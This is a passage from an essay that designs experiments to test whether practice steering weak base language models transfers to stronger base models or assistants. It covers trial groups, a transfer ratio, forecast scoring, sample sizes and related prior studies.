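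These results suggest that much of the advantage Anthropic found could come from differences between the users who stay and those who leave. However, a language model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who checked a sample of conversations agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time. Most Copilot users also weren't trying to get better at anything, and six months of looking up facts may teach someone very little about steering compared with six months of comparing continuations.

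### A trial with three kinds of practice

Researchers could remove the effect of self-selection by recruiting people who have never used a base model and randomly assigning them to three groups. For 20 hours, one group would practise on a weak model, another would practise on a strong model, and the third would write without a model. All three would then take the same test on a second strong model that none of them had used, so that the group trained on a strong model wouldn't benefit from already knowing the test model's quirks.

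All participants should first read the same short guide to steering. Much of what early GPT-3 users knew fits into such a guide, and Janus's claim is about the knowledge that doesn't. Participants should also practice using the branching interface on passages by human authors, so that unfamiliarity with it doesn't lower the writing group's scores.

In the test, each participant would try to reach a series of preset targets. A target might be a page of discussion in which a retired engineer objects to a footbridge and the designer concedes at the end. For each target, the participant could generate at most 50 paragraphs and type at most 30 words. The paragraph limit would keep participants from succeeding through patience alone, and the word limit would keep good writers from writing the page themselves. Judges who didn't know which group a text came from would decide whether it met the target.

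Participants would also forecast how texts continue, for example by giving the probability that the engineer will turn out to like the bridge. Researchers can score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. This part of the test measures participants' feel for the model separately from their taste and patience.

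Researchers have already tried parts of this design. The image experiment by Jahani and colleagues used random, blind assignment and an analysis registered in advance. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) compared the speed and earnings of workers who used models of different ability for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Neither experiment had people practise on one model before testing them on another.

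### Setting fair targets

A target is unfair if the test model can't produce it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, avoid this by sampling the target from the model itself and asking people to steer the model back to it. They split a disappointing result into two parts:

shortfall = (perfect result − model's best) + (model's best − user's result)

Suppose a perfect page scores 10, the best page a model can write scores 8, and a user gets a page that scores 5. Two points of the shortfall are due to the model and three to the steering. If the same user then gets a 7 from a model whose best page scores 9.5, the score has risen by two points, but the shortfall due to steering has shrunk by only half a point, from 3 to 2.5.

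Vafa and colleagues also ran a text experiment, in which 62 participants saw a news headline and a version that a language model had rewritten in a particular style. They had five attempts to get the model to produce the rewritten version. They couldn't use words from it unless the original headline also contained them, so that they couldn't just tell the model to repeat it. Separate raters were very satisfied with only 17 per cent of the results, and the fifth attempt was no more reliably close to the target than the first. Beginners seem to have plenty of room to improve, but a few attempts aren't enough to show whether practice helps.

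A similar ban on words would make the footbridge test harder to cheat, but it could also exaggerate the value of steering, because a plain request may be enough to get the right page in ordinary use. Researchers could apply the ban to half of the targets and compare the results with those for the other half.

The test also needs to measure how often people would succeed by luck. In their main experiment, on images, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. With as many attempts as the person had, these blind rewrites achieved 52 per cent of the person's improvement from first to best image, and with 20 attempts they achieved 87 per cent. In the footbridge test, 50 paragraphs make about ten pages. If one unsteered page in 100 happens to meet a target, a program that generates ten unsteered pages has a 9.6 per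 cent chance of meeting it at least once, and participants have to succeed more often than that.

### The transfer ratio

Let W be the success rate of the group that practised on the weak model, S that of the group that practised on the strong model, and U that of the group that only wrote. The transfer ratio is

R = (W − U) / (S − U)

If the weak-trained group reaches 52 per cent of its targets, the writers 40 per cent and the strong-trained group 60 per cent, the ratio is 12/20, or 0.6. Practice on the weak model then produced three fifths of the gain from the same hours on a strong model. A ratio of 0 means practice on the weak model helped no more than writing did, and a negative ratio means it did harm. The ratio could exceed 1, because a weak model that responds quickly gives more feedback per hour.

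Without the strong-trained group, researchers could show that early practice helps, but not premise (5), that it is worth the time. A 12-point gain from early practice would be impressive if practice on a strong model added 13 points, but much less so if it added 50.

The transfer ratio doesn't directly give the value of an hour's practice on the weak model, because people usually learn fastest at the beginning. Suppose an extra group practises on the strong model for only 8 hours and also reaches 52 per cent. Twenty hours on the weak model were worth 8 on the strong one, or 0.4 hours each, although the transfer ratio is 0.6. Early practice would be worthwhile only if an hour after the strong model's arrival were worth more than two and a half hours before it.

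The ratio becomes useless if S and U are almost equal, which could happen because the targets are so easy that everyone reaches them or because 20 hours of practice teach people nothing. A pilot study can rule out the first explanation by finding targets that untrained people reach a little less than half the time. Most people recruited today will already have used a chatbot. Random assignment spreads that experience evenly across the groups, but it may still narrow the gap between the groups.

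### Separating power from post-training

If people who practised on a weak base model do badly on a strong assistant, either the extra power or the post-training could be responsible. To find out which, researchers need five groups. Four would each practise on a different kind of model (weak base, strong base, weak assistant or strong assistant), and the fifth would practise writing instead. Everyone would take one test on a new strong base model and another on a new strong assistant, in random order. Llama 3.1, which West and Potts used, would suit the practice sessions because Meta published both base and post-trained versions in several sizes.

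Comparing how the two groups that practised on base models score on the base-model test shows the effect of a difference in power. Comparing the strong-base and strong-assistant groups on the assistant test shows the effect of post-training. If both base groups do badly with the assistant while the assistant groups do well, post-training is the likely cause of the gap.

Each test should last several hours so researchers can see how quickly people adjust. The table gives predictions for people who practised on the weak base model. For each test, S is the success rate of the group that practised on a strong model of the same type as the test model.

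| Hypothesis | Ratio on a strong base model | Ratio on a strong assistant | Progress during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | Near 1 | Near 1 | Level with the strong-trained group throughout |
| Transfer only between base models | Near 1 | Near 0 | Ahead of the writers only on the base model |
| Transfer only of the ability to adapt | Near 0 at first, then rising | Near 0 at first, then rising | Improves faster than the writers |
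| No transfer | Near 0 | Near 0 | Improves at the same rate as the writers |
| Negative transfer | Below 0 | Below 0 | Starts behind the writers and may catch up |

The forecasts help distinguish these hypotheses. If only the ability to adapt carries over, the weak-trained group's first forecasts should be no better than the writers' but should improve faster once participants see how the new model behaves. Real results may well fall between the rows, with a ratio of perhaps 0.7 on the base model and 0.2 on the assistant.

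### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let *d* be that difference, measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For half a standard deviation, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group. Five groups need 315 people, who would practise for 6,300 hours in total. At $15 an hour, roughly what Jahani and colleagues paid, the practice alone would cost about $95,000.

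Sixty-three people per group are enough to show whether a difference exists, but not to measure the transfer ratio precisely. Suppose success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With the success rates in the example, the measured ratio of 0.6 would be compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.9. Narrowing that range to about 0.45 to 0.75 would take about 250 people per group. A first trial could therefore distinguish full transfer from none, but it probably couldn't show whether the skill *mostly* carries over.

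### People who practised with one AI and then got another

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an older experiment that did switch people to a new system halfway through. Online workers decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin advised them and was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Accepting all the advice would break even on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example about blue squares.

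After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. Workers earned more when the new version made no new errors, but when it misjudged objects the old version had judged correctly, they earned less than workers who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin. They had to relearn when to trust the advice, and their results later recovered.

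This shows that people can do worse after an upgrade because they know the old system well. It doesn't quite show negative transfer, because there was no comparison with beginners who had used only the new version, and the workers who switched may still have done better than them. Bansal and colleagues also tested when people trust advice, which is closer to forecasting a model's behaviour than to writing prompts for it. But their method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could have people steer one language model for several sessions, replace it without notice, and add a group that starts on the replacement.

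### Cheaper tests

Replaying old prompts on new models costs little, but the results vary. *The language of prompting* (2023) tested five language models and found that prompts generally carried over poorly from one model to another. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) took ten prompts that a program had found on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and used them unchanged on two models with about 30 billion. The prompts made both larger models' answers more varied and original but lowered their quality somewhat. The program also searched for new prompts on one of the larger models, and those worked better still.

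Researchers who replay old prompts also need new ones to learn anything about the people who wrote them. They could run a GPT-3 veteran's old prompt, the veteran's new prompt and a newcomer's new prompt on the same newer model. If the success rates are 45, 60 and 60 per cent respectively, the veteran has adapted well but has no advantage over the newcomer.

The day a developer releases a model is a good time to compare people who practised on GPT-3 with people who started later, because neither group has practised on the new model. The groups should have similar writing ability, subject knowledge and time spent on recent models, so that the main difference is the practice on GPT-3. Matching the groups this way can't fully correct for the veterans having chosen to practise, since the curiosity that drew them to GPT-3 in 2020 may be what makes them good now.

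There may also be too few veterans. With 15 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Newcomers are easier to find, but even 60 of them would lower that threshold only to about 0.8 standard deviations.

Veterans could also register forecasts before a release, such as how often an opening will lead to a usable story, whether a planted sentence will change a reply's ending, or which of two prompts will work better. Researchers would publish the forecasts, run the tests once the model is out, and compare the veterans' scores with those of newcomers. They should also score a simple rule that assumes the new model will behave exactly like the old one. Veterans who can't beat that rule know the old model well but have no special insight into its successor. A good forecaster may still be poor at steering, so this test covers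 only part of Janus's claim.

### What result would refute Janus

The strict version of the prediction, which concerns stronger base models, would be seriously undermined if practice on a strong base model clearly helped people steer another one, while practice on a weak base model helped no more than writing did, either at the start of the test or after several hours. A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. With 250 people per group and a measured ratio of 0, plausible ratios would reach only about 0.17, which would rule out most of what the prediction claims.

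If the ratio is high on the base model but near 0 on the assistant, the strict prediction still stands, and only its extension to assistants fails. If even the strong-trained group does no better than the writers, the trial cannot show whether the skill transfers. That result would cast doubt on premise (1), or at least on the idea that people can acquire the skill in 20 hours.

Janus could reasonably object that 20 hours is far too short. Six months of practice at three hours a day comes to about 540 hours, 27 times as much. Beginners may spend their first 20 hours learning to reject dull continuations and keep prompts short, which would help with almost any model. They may only later learn in detail how one model behaves. A short trial would then overestimate how well an expert's skill carries over. It could also underestimate this, if the ability to diagnose unfamiliar behaviour takes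 months to develop and carries over best.

Researchers could check the direction of the error by having separate groups stop practicing after 5, 20 and 80 hours. If the transfer ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4, what people learn later is probably more specific to the model they practiced on. Beyond 80 hours, a trial would have to follow a few committed people for months, and paid volunteers may never become as absorbed as Janus was.

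Janus usually explored without a fixed goal, and long practice may teach a skill at this that preset targets don't measure. An experiment could test for it by giving participants a day to develop any idea they like with the new model. Judges who don't know the participants' training could then rate the results for originality and usefulness. These ratings would be less reliable than checking for a preset target, such as whether an engineer objects to a footbridge, but the task would be closer to the work Janus wanted to do.
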